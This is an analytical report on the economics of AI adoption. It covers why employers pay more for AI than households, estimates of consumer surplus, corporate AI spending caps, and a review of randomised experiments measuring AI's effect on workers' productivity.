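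Both arguments would matter much less if computing for AI became cheap enough, and it seems to be getting cheaper. According to the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes, a task costs about 40 per cent less with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

The figure measures what customers pay. Anthropic's own costs may have fallen by less, because a seller can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit. The figure also comes from a company that was preparing to sell shares.

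A few cuts of this size would let the free service with 100 users offer the agent task. One 40 per cent cut would lower the cost of a task to $1.44, which is still more than the $1.05 available for each free user. A second cut would lower it to 86 cents, and a fifth to about 19 cents, so each free user could have five tasks a month. If prices keep falling like this, sellers could eventually give away work that is too expensive to offer free today.

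This assumes that people keep asking for the same work, and many do not. A company that spent $10,000 a month on Opus 5 could do the same work with Opus 5.5 for $6,000, but giving the new model two thirds more tasks would bring the bill back to $10,000. Anthropic's revenue grew in the third quarter despite its lower prices, so increased usage more than made up for them.

Free users could follow the same path. If agents become as cheap as chat is now, people may expect free agents, and sellers will have to decide whether to provide them or keep the chips for paying customers. It's unclear whether computing will stay scarce enough to force that choice, and Thompson himself doesn't think the shortage will last forever.

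### How much of business spending cost explains

Cost explains fairly well which uses are free. More than a billion people can use ChatGPT every week partly because most of their questions are short, and subscriptions and advertising can pay for short answers. Work that takes hundreds of times as much computing is done mainly for customers who pay for it, through a more expensive plan or by the token.

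The cost of each use does less to explain why so many of those customers are businesses. A seller with high costs needs customers who pay, but they don't have to be businesses. Anyone can open an API account and buy Sonnet 5.5's tokens at the same $2 and $10 as a small company, and a family could spend $2.40 on having an agent plan its holiday. Few households seem to do this often enough to show up in the sellers' accounts.

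Businesses also pay much more than the computing costs. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue, most of which came from businesses, was more than twice what it spent on all computing, including training new models. High running costs alone don't explain why customers' bills have grown, because prices have fallen. A company could have matched its Opus 5 results with Opus 5.5 for about 40 per cent less, yet Anthropic's existing business customers now spend about nine times as much as a year ago.

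## Why an employer will pay more than a household

If an agent does a task for $2.40 and saves an hour of work that costs an employer $60 in wages, taxes and benefits, the employer could pay ten times as much for the task and still come out ahead. A family might also save an hour by paying an agent $2.40 to plan its holiday, but nobody would have paid the family for that hour.

### The employer's calculation

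An employer can estimate its willingness to pay for an AI assistant, meaning the most it would pay, by multiplying the hours the assistant saves by the hourly cost of labour and by the share of the saved time that becomes useful output. It then subtracts the cost of checking the assistant's work, connecting it to the company's systems and training staff to use it.

Suppose a seat that costs $30 a month saves an office worker three hours a week, or 13 hours a month. At $60 an hour, that time comes to $780, which is 26 times the price of the seat.

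The employer pays the worker the same salary as before, so it gains from the $780 of saved time only if she does something useful with the 13 hours. She might take on another client, but she might also polish slides that nobody will read, or wait for a manager who approves her reports no faster than before. If a quarter of the saved time becomes useful output, the employer gains $195 a month.

AI can also speed up work that matters little. A programmer might use AI to build a tool in one hour instead of five, but never ask whether anyone needs it because building it was so easy. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey about AI tools. It defined value as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

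The table shows what remains of the $195 after subtracting the other costs, assuming that a colleague on the same pay spends 15 minutes a week checking the work and that integration and training cost $720 per worker, spread over two years.

| Per worker each month | Low-stakes work | Work with costly mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Useful time saved | $195 | $195 |
| Checking | −$65 | −$65 |
| Integration and training | −$30 | −$30 |
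| Seat | −$30 | −$30 |
| Mistakes that nobody catches | $0 | −$200 |
| Gain or loss | $70 | −$130 |

In the last column, one worker in 50 lets through a mistake each month that costs $10,000, perhaps because a wrong figure in a bid commits the company to doing a job at a loss. That averages $200 per worker, so the employer loses money even though the AI saves as much time as before. Another 15 minutes of checking a week would cost $65 per worker each month, leaving a gain of only $5 even if it caught every mistake.

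Every figure here except the price of the seat is an assumption, including the three hours. Under these assumptions, the employer would pay up to $100 for a seat used for low-stakes work, but it will not have to if several sellers offer a similar assistant for $30.

### What a household gets for its money

A parent might also save three hours a week by using AI to plan meals, fill in forms and help with homework. At $60 an hour, her time would be worth the same $780. But she was not paying anyone to do these tasks, so doing them faster does not reduce her spending. To pay for a subscription, she has to give up something else she would have bought.

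A consumer can sometimes save money with AI too, just as an employer would, if it lets her do without a $300 tax adviser. Someone who works for herself can also use the saved time to earn more, which is one reason prosumers pay for AI.

Most households can also use ChatGPT or Gemini for free, so they will pay only for what the paid version adds. If the free version is worth $50 a month to the parent and the paid one $60, she will not pay $20 a month to upgrade, although she values AI at much more than $20.

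Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, while the main sellers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the estimate from their Wall Street Journal article. They multiplied 82.3 million users by $98 a month and then by twelve, according to a set of slides by Collis.

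The $98 comes from a survey described in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 and 2026, the researchers asked AI users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random. Someone who turns down $20 presumably values a month of AI at more than $20, so the share of people who turn down each amount shows how many value AI above that amount. The researchers fitted a curve to these shares and used it to calculate the average value.

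By March 2026 the average valuation had risen to $124.50 a month and the total to $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average fell slightly between March and July, so the latest increase in the total came from new users.

The 2024 figure is the least certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues date the same $98 average to July 2025, and they mention a smaller December 2024 survey in which half of users would have given up AI for 52 cents or less. The $97 billion may therefore combine the number of users in 2024 with how much people valued AI in mid-2025.

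Even the later totals are far above what consumers pay. Consumers worldwide paid OpenAI and Anthropic an estimated $5 billion to $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $20 billion to $34 billion.

Collis's figures help explain the difference. About half of users would rather keep AI for a month than take $3, 42 per cent would turn down $20, and 12 per cent would turn down $400. Suppose one company owned every AI tool and charged $20 a month. If people's choices matched their answers, 42 per cent would subscribe, and the company would collect $8.42 per user, less than a tenth of the $98. Most of the value belongs to a minority who would pay far more than $20, and the company could not easily identify them.

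Real companies can collect even less, because they compete. Respondents in 2026 used 2.6 AI products on average, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI. If OpenAI started charging everyone, many people could switch to Gemini.

The survey also measures how much money people would accept to give up AI, which can be much more than they could pay to keep it. A student with $40 in her account might refuse $200 to give up AI for the month before her exams, but she could not pay $200 to keep it. The questions were also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to act on their answers.

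Some of this consumer surplus comes from using AI at work. Nearly half of the respondents did so, and their typical valuation was about $9 a month higher than that of otherwise similar users. A worker who relies on a free account to write her reports would want compensation for losing it, even though much of the benefit goes to her employer.

Households have become somewhat more willing to pay. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that only 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, or 5.6 per cent, were paying consumers in February 2026. The share has since risen to about 8 per cent. But Willison calls subscriptions of $10 to $20 a month only an "OK business" and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have found a much better one in agents.

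### What employers pay for each worker

Most employers don't pay much more for each worker than a household would. Rijo reported that employers on Anthropic's enterprise plan pay less than $75 a month on average for each worker who doesn't write code. On software teams at a typical company, the median user's AI cost about $5 a month in August 2025 and $81 ten months later, according to Jellyfish. Jellyfish sells software for managing such teams, so it has an interest in employers worrying about these bills.

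The heaviest users cost far more. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, a Chinese news report by 张, says Microsoft found that some of its engineers used $500 to $2,000 of tokens a month on Claude Code alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

| Workers | AI cost per person each month |
|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise users who do not write code | Less than $75 on average |
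| Median user in software teams at a typical company | $81 |
| Some Microsoft engineers, for Claude Code alone | $500 to $2,000 |
| Median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | About $50,000, assuming 21 working days |

Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so this valuation overstates what it spends. But when chips are scarce, the list price is a fair guide to the opportunity cost. The value of this use has also been growing very fast.

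Saving a researcher's time could not by itself justify $2,400 a day. Even if she costs $200 an hour, AI would have to save her 12 hours of work every day. OpenAI must expect the agents to do work that it would not otherwise have paid anyone to do, such as running overnight experiments that no researcher had time for.

An assistant can't save a worker more hours than she works, which limits what a seat is worth to an employer. An agent that works by itself has no such limit, so it is worth buying more of its work as long as the next task brings in more than it costs. A software company may have thousands of tasks like that, but a household soon runs out of them because it needs only one plan for a summer holiday, for example.

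### How little the price of a task seems to matter

If labour costs much more than computing, employers should care more about what AI can do than about its price. Anthropic tested this with a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and API customers' software. It sorted them by task and compared how often each task appeared with its average cost.

The more expensive tasks were more common, probably because Claude was better at them or customers got more from them. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks, but customers bought far more of them.

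To allow for this, Anthropic compared tasks within the same broad occupational group that people approached in similar ways in the Claude app. Among these, a task that cost 1 per cent more appeared 0.29 per cent less often. At that rate, a 10 per cent price cut would increase use by only about 3 per cent.

In the example, a 10 per cent cut in the price of a $2.40 task saves 24 cents, about what the $60-an-hour worker costs in 15 seconds. An employer that did not think the task worth doing at $2.40 is unlikely to change its mind at $2.16.

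Anthropic calls the result preliminary. The study compared different tasks at one time and did not observe how customers responded when a price changed. If a customer had moved to a cheaper rival, the study would not have shown why. It also left out tasks that nobody bought because they cost too much, which are the ones where price matters most. The data also come from before agents multiplied many companies' bills.

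Later evidence fits the employer's calculation only loosely. Anthropic (2026) matched work-related conversations with Claude to the occupations that usually do such work. Conversations typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those typical of the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors, and their tasks used about two and a half times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, and their tasks used only a twentieth as many. Much of this probably reflects the kind of work people ask for. A question about a drug may need only a short answer, however well paid the person asking.

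### Why programming came first

Anthropic (2026) found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 44 per cent of use through its API, more than four times the share of office and administrative work, which came second. Businesses also bought a narrow range of work. The ten most common tasks rose from 28 per cent of API use in August 2025 to 32 per cent that November.

Employers have an unusually strong reason to pay for AI that writes code, mainly because a computer can check much of the output. An agent that writes code to calculate sales tax can run it on a hundred invoices, find that three of the answers are wrong and fix the code before a programmer looks at it. This lowers both the cost of checking and the number of mistakes that get through. An employer can't use a similar test to find out whether a court would enforce a contract drafted by AI.

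Tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Code can calculate the right tax on every invoice and also expose customers' addresses to anyone on the internet, so companies still need people to review it.

Programmers are also expensive. If one costs $100 an hour and turns a quarter of the three hours she saves each week into useful output, that output is worth $325 a month, compared with $195 for the office worker.

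The people who decide whether to buy coding tools often understand them. A head of engineering has usually been a programmer, so she can try an agent on a problem she knows well and read the code it produces. A finance director who is asked to buy AI for the sales team has to rely more on what the team and the vendor tell him.

Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that a programming team usually keeps its code in one place, where an agent can read all of it. By contrast, a plan for winning back an important customer may depend on an argument two years ago that nobody wrote down. Longer answers seem to need disproportionately more information. In the API data, a task with twice as much input had only about 30 per cent more output. A company whose information is spread across old systems and people's memories may therefore have to spend a lot organising it before AI is much use for complicated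 work.

These advantages explain why programming came first, but other work may follow. At OpenAI, most legal, finance and recruiting staff began to use the company's coding agent, Codex, around April 2026, later than its technical departments. The average lawyer there now gets more than 85 per cent of her AI-generated text from Codex rather than a chatbot. But OpenAI is not a typical employer, because its lawyers can ask the people who built the agent for help.

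### Testing AI on paid work

Employers outside programming have less evidence of what AI can do. OpenAI tried to measure this with GDPval, a benchmark it published in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the documents each task needed. Other professionals then compared a model's work with an expert's without knowing which was which.

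In the first results, the graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Both models are older than the GPT-6 models the company now sells.

An employer can use a score like this to estimate how much work someone may have to redo. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours at $60 an hour, or $420. If AI does it instead, she spends an hour checking the result, which costs $60, and does the whole task herself if the result isn't good enough. With a model that succeeds half the time, the average cost is $60 plus half of $420, or $270. With one that succeeds 83 per cent of the time, it is about $131. These averages leave out the cost of the AI, which is too small to matter much in either case.

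This assumes that she notices every failure, and a nurse or lawyer in a hurry may not. But work that graders rank below an expert's can still be good enough to use, so she may have to redo less than the score suggests.

GDPval also gives the model the documents and clear instructions. In many jobs, finding the documents and working out what the client wants take much of the seven hours. An employer that has to do this for the AI will save less than the benchmark suggests.

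### What makes employers hesitate

A household can try Claude in a few minutes, but a hospital first has to find out where its patients' records would go, whether its contracts allow this and who would be responsible if the AI made a mistake. According to Rijo, Anthropic's prospectus warns of risks for buyers including made-up answers, changes to usage limits and the withdrawal of models that customers have built into their work.

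Such reviews cost money before the AI saves any. Suppose a security review costs $50,000 and the company gains $70 a month from each worker with a seat, as in the table. A company with 200 such workers recovers the cost in less than four months, while one with 20 needs about three years. If the larger company takes six months to approve the purchase, it forgoes another $84,000 in gains. Small firms can avoid much of this expense and delay by skipping the review, as many probably do, but a small law firm that cites an invented precedent in court may be in as much trouble as a large one.

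Liability makes employers more cautious than consumers about the same error. A bad recipe spoils one dinner for a family, but a food company that prints it on a million packets may have to recall them.

In 2026 many employers that had already bought AI began to worry about the cost. Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools by April and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to 张. Walmart, Meta and AT&T also restricted use. Apple did the same in the autumn, as Tilo (2026) reported in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*. The limit for some engineers fell from $300 to $200 a day, according to Blake (2026) in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*.

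Some of the spending had clearly been wasteful. Amazon ranked employees by how much AI they used, and some ran up large bills to climb the ranking, which Amazon has since dropped (Constantin 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Meta had considered AI use in performance reviews (Landymore 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Employees rewarded for using tokens have a reason to use them whether or not they help, so companies' spending in early 2026 is an unreliable guide to what they gained. Landymore also reports that a senior Uber executive saw no clear productivity gains to match the cost.

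The limits are still very high by household standards. Uber's $1,500 would pay for 75 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, and an Apple engineer who used her full $200 every working day would spend about $4,200 a month. Employers that allow this much seem to think that some of the work is worth a great deal but that they can't tell which, and a limit makes employees choose what to use AI for.

The limits also suggest that businesses do care about price, probably because of the total bill rather than the cost of any one task. An employer can ignore $2.40, but not a thousand such tasks a month from each of 5,000 engineers, which would cost $12 million a month. It can also respond to prices by switching models, which Anthropic's study did not measure. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56 per cent by sending work to cheaper models when they could handle it.

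Not every company has cut back. At an event in June, the head of engineering at Databricks, which sells data management software, said the company set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets, 张 reported. Among businesses on Ramp, the heaviest spenders on AI paid about $7,500 per employee a month in June and more in September, despite the limits at a few famous companies.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has tried to make individual projects justify what they spend on AI. Under a memo that leaked in October, it would pay $29 a month from central funds for each employee's use of Claude. *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported that some had been spending thousands. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reports that Accenture denied $29 was a firm limit, and explains that further spending needs approval and comes out of a project's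 budget. A consultant who wants another $500 of Claude therefore has to persuade whoever runs the project that it will be worth more than $500 to the client's work.

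## What controlled experiments show about productivity

The employer's calculation assumed that a $30 seat saves an office worker three hours a week. Workers' own estimates are not a reliable check, because they can misjudge how long a job would have taken without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead, since if a company's keenest programmers adopt it first, they may already have been its fastest.

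In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who can use AI (the treatment group) and who can't (the control group). If both groups are large enough, they should be similar in other ways, so any clear difference in their work is probably due to AI.

### Short tasks and early models

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, tested ChatGPT a few months after its launch, when it ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They recruited 453 professionals online, including marketers, data analysts and managers, and paid them to do two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, they asked half the participants to sign up for ChatGPT and let them use it for the second. The control group signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to make the same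 effort.

The control group averaged 27 minutes on the second task, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes, or 40 per cent, less. Graders from the same professions, who didn't know which group had written each piece, also gave the ChatGPT group's work 18 per cent higher marks. People who had done badly on the first task wrote better and faster with ChatGPT, while those who had done well only got faster.

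Most of the improvement came from ChatGPT's own writing. A third of the treatment group handed in ChatGPT's first answer unchanged, and those who edited it usually spent only a few minutes on it. Their work got no higher marks than unedited ChatGPT answers. An employer could conclude that each writer should now produce more, or that it needs fewer writers.

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that suited ChatGPT, since participants needed no knowledge of a particular company and nobody checked their facts. Two weeks later, participants who used ChatGPT in their own jobs rated its usefulness there at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 during the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it had too little information about their customers or products.

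After two months, 42 per cent of the treatment group had used ChatGPT for their jobs in the previous week, compared with 27 per cent of the control group. The people asked to try ChatGPT were chosen at random, so this is better evidence that trying AI once leads people to use it at work than any survey could provide.

Programmers had saved even more time in an experiment the year before. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server, and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot just before it went on sale. Copilot then ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model. Among those who finished, Copilot users averaged 71 minutes and the others averaged 161.

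That is a saving of 56 per cent, but only 35 people in each group finished, so the true figure could be from 21 to 89 per cent. Writing a simple web server is also a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included many examples.

Peng and colleagues also asked the freelancers for the highest monthly price at which they would want to be told about Copilot's release, which should be at least as much as they would actually pay. Those who had used Copilot named $27 on average, while the control group, who had only seen a short video, named $17. Trying the tool raised the price people named, but $27 is still very little for a tool that more than halved the time a task took.

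Many of the freelancers lived in India or Pakistan, and the typical participant earned between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. The 90 minutes saved on this task are worth about $11 to a freelancer earning $15,000 a year, but $150 to an employer whose programmers cost $100 an hour.

Researchers ran a more demanding test with GPT-4 at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. In the first part, 385 consultants had up to 18 tasks for the launch of a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. The consultants with GPT-4 finished more than 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 82 per cent in the control group, and they reached the last question about a quarter sooner. Graders also scored their answers 30 to 34 per cent higher.

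For the second part, the researchers designed a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to recommend the most promising of a company's brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 60 and 71 per cent in the two groups with GPT-4.

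GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models might well solve this case. But they will still make other mistakes, and consultants who would have found the right answer alone may accept a model's wrong one. An employer that saw only the shoe results would miss this risk, and one bad recommendation could cost the employer more than it saves by having many press releases written faster.

### Trials inside companies

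Customer support is a harder test than a set task, because workers do not know what the next customer will ask. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a large American business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, long before ChatGPT. The assistant used one of OpenAI's GPT models to suggest replies, which workers could use, change or ignore.

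Access to the assistant was random only in a small pilot. Other workers got it at different times because only two people were available to teach them how to use it and the company's budget for licences was limited. The researchers compared how each worker's results changed after she got the assistant with how other workers' results changed over the same months.

Workers who got the assistant resolved 2.0 chats an hour beforehand and 2.5 afterwards, a rise of 25 per cent, but some of that would have happened anyway as they gained experience. After allowing for this and for seasonal changes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant increased chats resolved per hour by 15 per cent.

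The least experienced and least skilled workers resolved about 30 per cent more issues. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The AI supplier had trained the model to imitate top performers, so beginners could learn those workers' methods from it, but the top performers themselves probably had little to learn. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff, also found some evidence that AI disrupted how the best workers did their jobs.

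The employer may have gained in ways that chats per hour do not measure. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer of the newer workers quit. By industry estimates, 60 per cent of such workers leave each year, and each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000. If a company with 1,000 workers cut that rate to 55 per cent, it would save $500,000 to $1 million a year.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments at three other companies, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, which each gave a coding assistant to randomly chosen developers. According to slides by Cui and colleagues, the assistant was GitHub Copilot, and the researchers could follow developers for up to 14 months.

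Among 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The results varied a lot between the companies, and the true average gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. If developers worked the same hours as before, completing 26 per cent more tasks means spending about 21 per cent less time on each, which is a large saving but much smaller than the 56 per cent saved on the web server task.

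*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a much wider range of jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 office workers for about six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long both groups spent on email, meetings and documents. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

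Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Giving them Copilot licences reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, but many hardly used Copilot, and one in ten never did. For workers who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31 per cent.

An employer pays for every seat, so it should compare the bill with the 1.3 hours saved per week, which is less than half of the three hours assumed earlier. At $60 an hour, and with a quarter of the saved time used productively, 1.3 hours a week is worth about $84 a month. That would cover a $30 seat, but not the $125 for the seat, training and checking together in the earlier example. Some of the saved time was also the employees' own, as regular users spent about 50 minutes a week less on email outside working hours.

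Workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it could write a summary or recap the last ten minutes of discussion, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that meetings may have become so useful that people moved more of their work into them.

Dillon and colleagues found little sign of that, because people went to much the same kinds of meetings as before. They think coordination is a better explanation. A worker can change how she handles her email without asking anyone, but she can't shorten the weekly sales meeting unless her colleagues agree. The typical worker in the trial had only one close colleague with Copilot.

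Copilot also sped up work on documents without changing workers' jobs. Documents that workers wrote with colleagues, which took 12 days on average, were ready about three days sooner, but workers did not write more of them or take over new ones from other people.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial in which AI made people slower. METR, the group that asked people about speed and value separately, ran the trial and wanted to avoid counting finished tasks, because AI can raise the count without more work getting done. For example, a programmer might split one large change into two.

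METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list their tasks in advance. It then randomly assigned each task, with even odds, to be done with or without AI, so each person worked both ways. The 246 tasks were real improvements to open-source projects and took two hours on average. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

The trial ran from February to June 2025. When the programmers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of the time.

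Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. Before they started, they expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning specialists 38 per cent.

The programmers recorded their own hours, so they presumably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. At these averages, a task that needed two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it. A programmer who believed AI had saved her 20 per cent of the time would have thought the same task needed about three hours without it.

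To find out where the time went, METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, about ten seconds at a time. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it instructing the model, waiting for it and checking what it wrote. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most of them reported having to make major changes to its code.

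Becker and colleagues think the programmers' expertise helps explain the slowdown, which was greater on familiar tasks. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years may see at once which lines to change, and explaining the change to a model can take longer than making it. The projects were also very large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew things about them that nobody had written down.

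This was therefore a difficult setting for AI, and the trial does not show that AI slowed most programmers down in early 2025. The trial was also small, so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The researchers thought AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The models they tested are also now well out of date.

The gap between the programmers' perceived and actual speed is harder to dismiss. They did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped. They were good at estimating which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took overall.

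People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers who wrote a web server with Copilot thought it had made them 35 per cent more productive, but they took 56 per cent less time than the control group.

An employer that relies on its staff's impressions could therefore buy far too much AI or far too little. In METR's spring 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but typical estimates of how much more valuable it made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

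The respondents also thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. They may be right, since they were different people from the programmers in the trial and had different jobs, but those programmers would probably have given a similar answer.

### Why METR could not repeat its trial

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code were spreading. It included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4 per cent less. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

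METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. It would save her five hours out of 20, or 25 per cent. But if she leaves those five tasks off her list, the trial will show no time saved.

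Agents also made time harder to measure, because a programmer can start an agent on one task and do something else while it works. If she spends 10 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for an hour, the task could count as either 10 or 70 minutes. Her employer would care more about the 10 minutes of paid time, while a customer waiting for the work would care about the full 70.

The refusals are evidence that programmers value AI. METR offered them $50 an hour to work on projects of their own choosing, and some turned it down. A real choice like this is more convincing than an answer to a hypothetical question about giving up AI for $20. But it is weak evidence that AI made them faster, since they may just have enjoyed working with it more. The pay was also only a third of what METR offered in the first trial, so some might have refused anyway.

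METR is considering several new designs, each with its own problems. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade enthusiasts to work without AI, but would cost more per hour. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, as in the web server experiment, but then they would not be studying programmers' ordinary work. They could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. Even fewer enthusiasts might then take part, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect.

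Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for 7,524 changes made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed for each change. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed, that person's output would have taken more than 24 hours of work without AI.

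If these estimates are roughly right, agents can already increase one person's output far more than any of the trials found. But there was no control group, and the models' estimates of how long people take may be wrong. Some of the contributors are also building the agent, and they presumably use it better than most people. And without an agent, an engineer might not have thought some of the changes were worth several days of work.

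Saving time is worth little to an employer if the work is bad. Most of the programming experiments provide little evidence about quality, and Peng and colleagues measured it only with a set of automatic tests. In METR's second trial, some programmers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they had used AI. If AI leads people to do more testing, a count of hours will understate its benefit, but if it leads them to skip some, their colleagues may later lose more time than the programmers saved.

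### The results side by side

| Study | People and work | AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support workers | Assistant using a GPT model, from 2020 | 15% more chats resolved per hour |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers, one set task | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 56% less time |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals, set writing tasks | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, 2023 | 40% less time, 18% higher marks |
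| Boston Consulting Group, shoe launch | 385 consultants, set tasks | GPT-4, 2023 | 30% to 34% higher marks |
| Boston Consulting Group, misleading case | Consultants, one set case | GPT-4, 2023 | Correct answers fell from 84.5% to 60% and 71% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers, ordinary work | GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks completed |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 office workers, ordinary work | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | 1.3 hours a week less email, no change in meetings |
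| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers, 246 of their own tasks | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR | 57 programmers, more than 800 of their own tasks | Coding tools including agents, from August 2025 | 4% to 18% less time, but unreliable |

The largest time savings come from experiments in which researchers set the tasks, and the effects are generally smaller in people's ordinary work. A set task, like those in GDPval, comes with instructions and documents that an employee would often have to find herself. Differences between the models probably don't fully explain the gap, since METR's programmers had much better models than the freelancers of 2022.

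Researchers still have good reasons to assign tasks. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a task that required no industry-specific experience in order to compare people with more and less education. This makes the result less useful to employers, whose staff do need such experience.

Beginners gained most in several of these studies, so a company with many new support workers could gain more from an assistant than one with experienced staff. But beginners tend to earn less, so saving an hour of their time is worth less to the company. METR's result with experts may no longer hold, since agents can now do much more of a task without instructions.

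None of these experiments tested the models that companies were buying in late 2026, so the effects could be quite different in size now. Spending has changed even more, so a trial of a $30 seat is little help in deciding whether an engineer should use $2,000 of tokens a month.

### From one worker's hours to a company's bill

A trial that compares individual workers can miss extra work for their colleagues. In METR's first trial, another programmer usually reviewed each finished change. The researchers counted the time the author spent on corrections after the review, but not the time the reviewer spent reading. If AI saves the author 30 minutes but adds 40 minutes of reading for the reviewer, a trial like this would record a 30-minute saving even though the company lost ten minutes overall.

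Such trials can also miss benefits that depend on everyone having AI. If Copilot's notes are good enough, a department of 30 people might cancel a weekly one-hour meeting and save 30 working hours a week. One employee with a licence can't cancel the meeting for everyone else. The Microsoft trial would probably have missed such savings, because each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time. Even in teams with an above-average share of Copilot users, an average of only 37 per cent of close colleagues had it.

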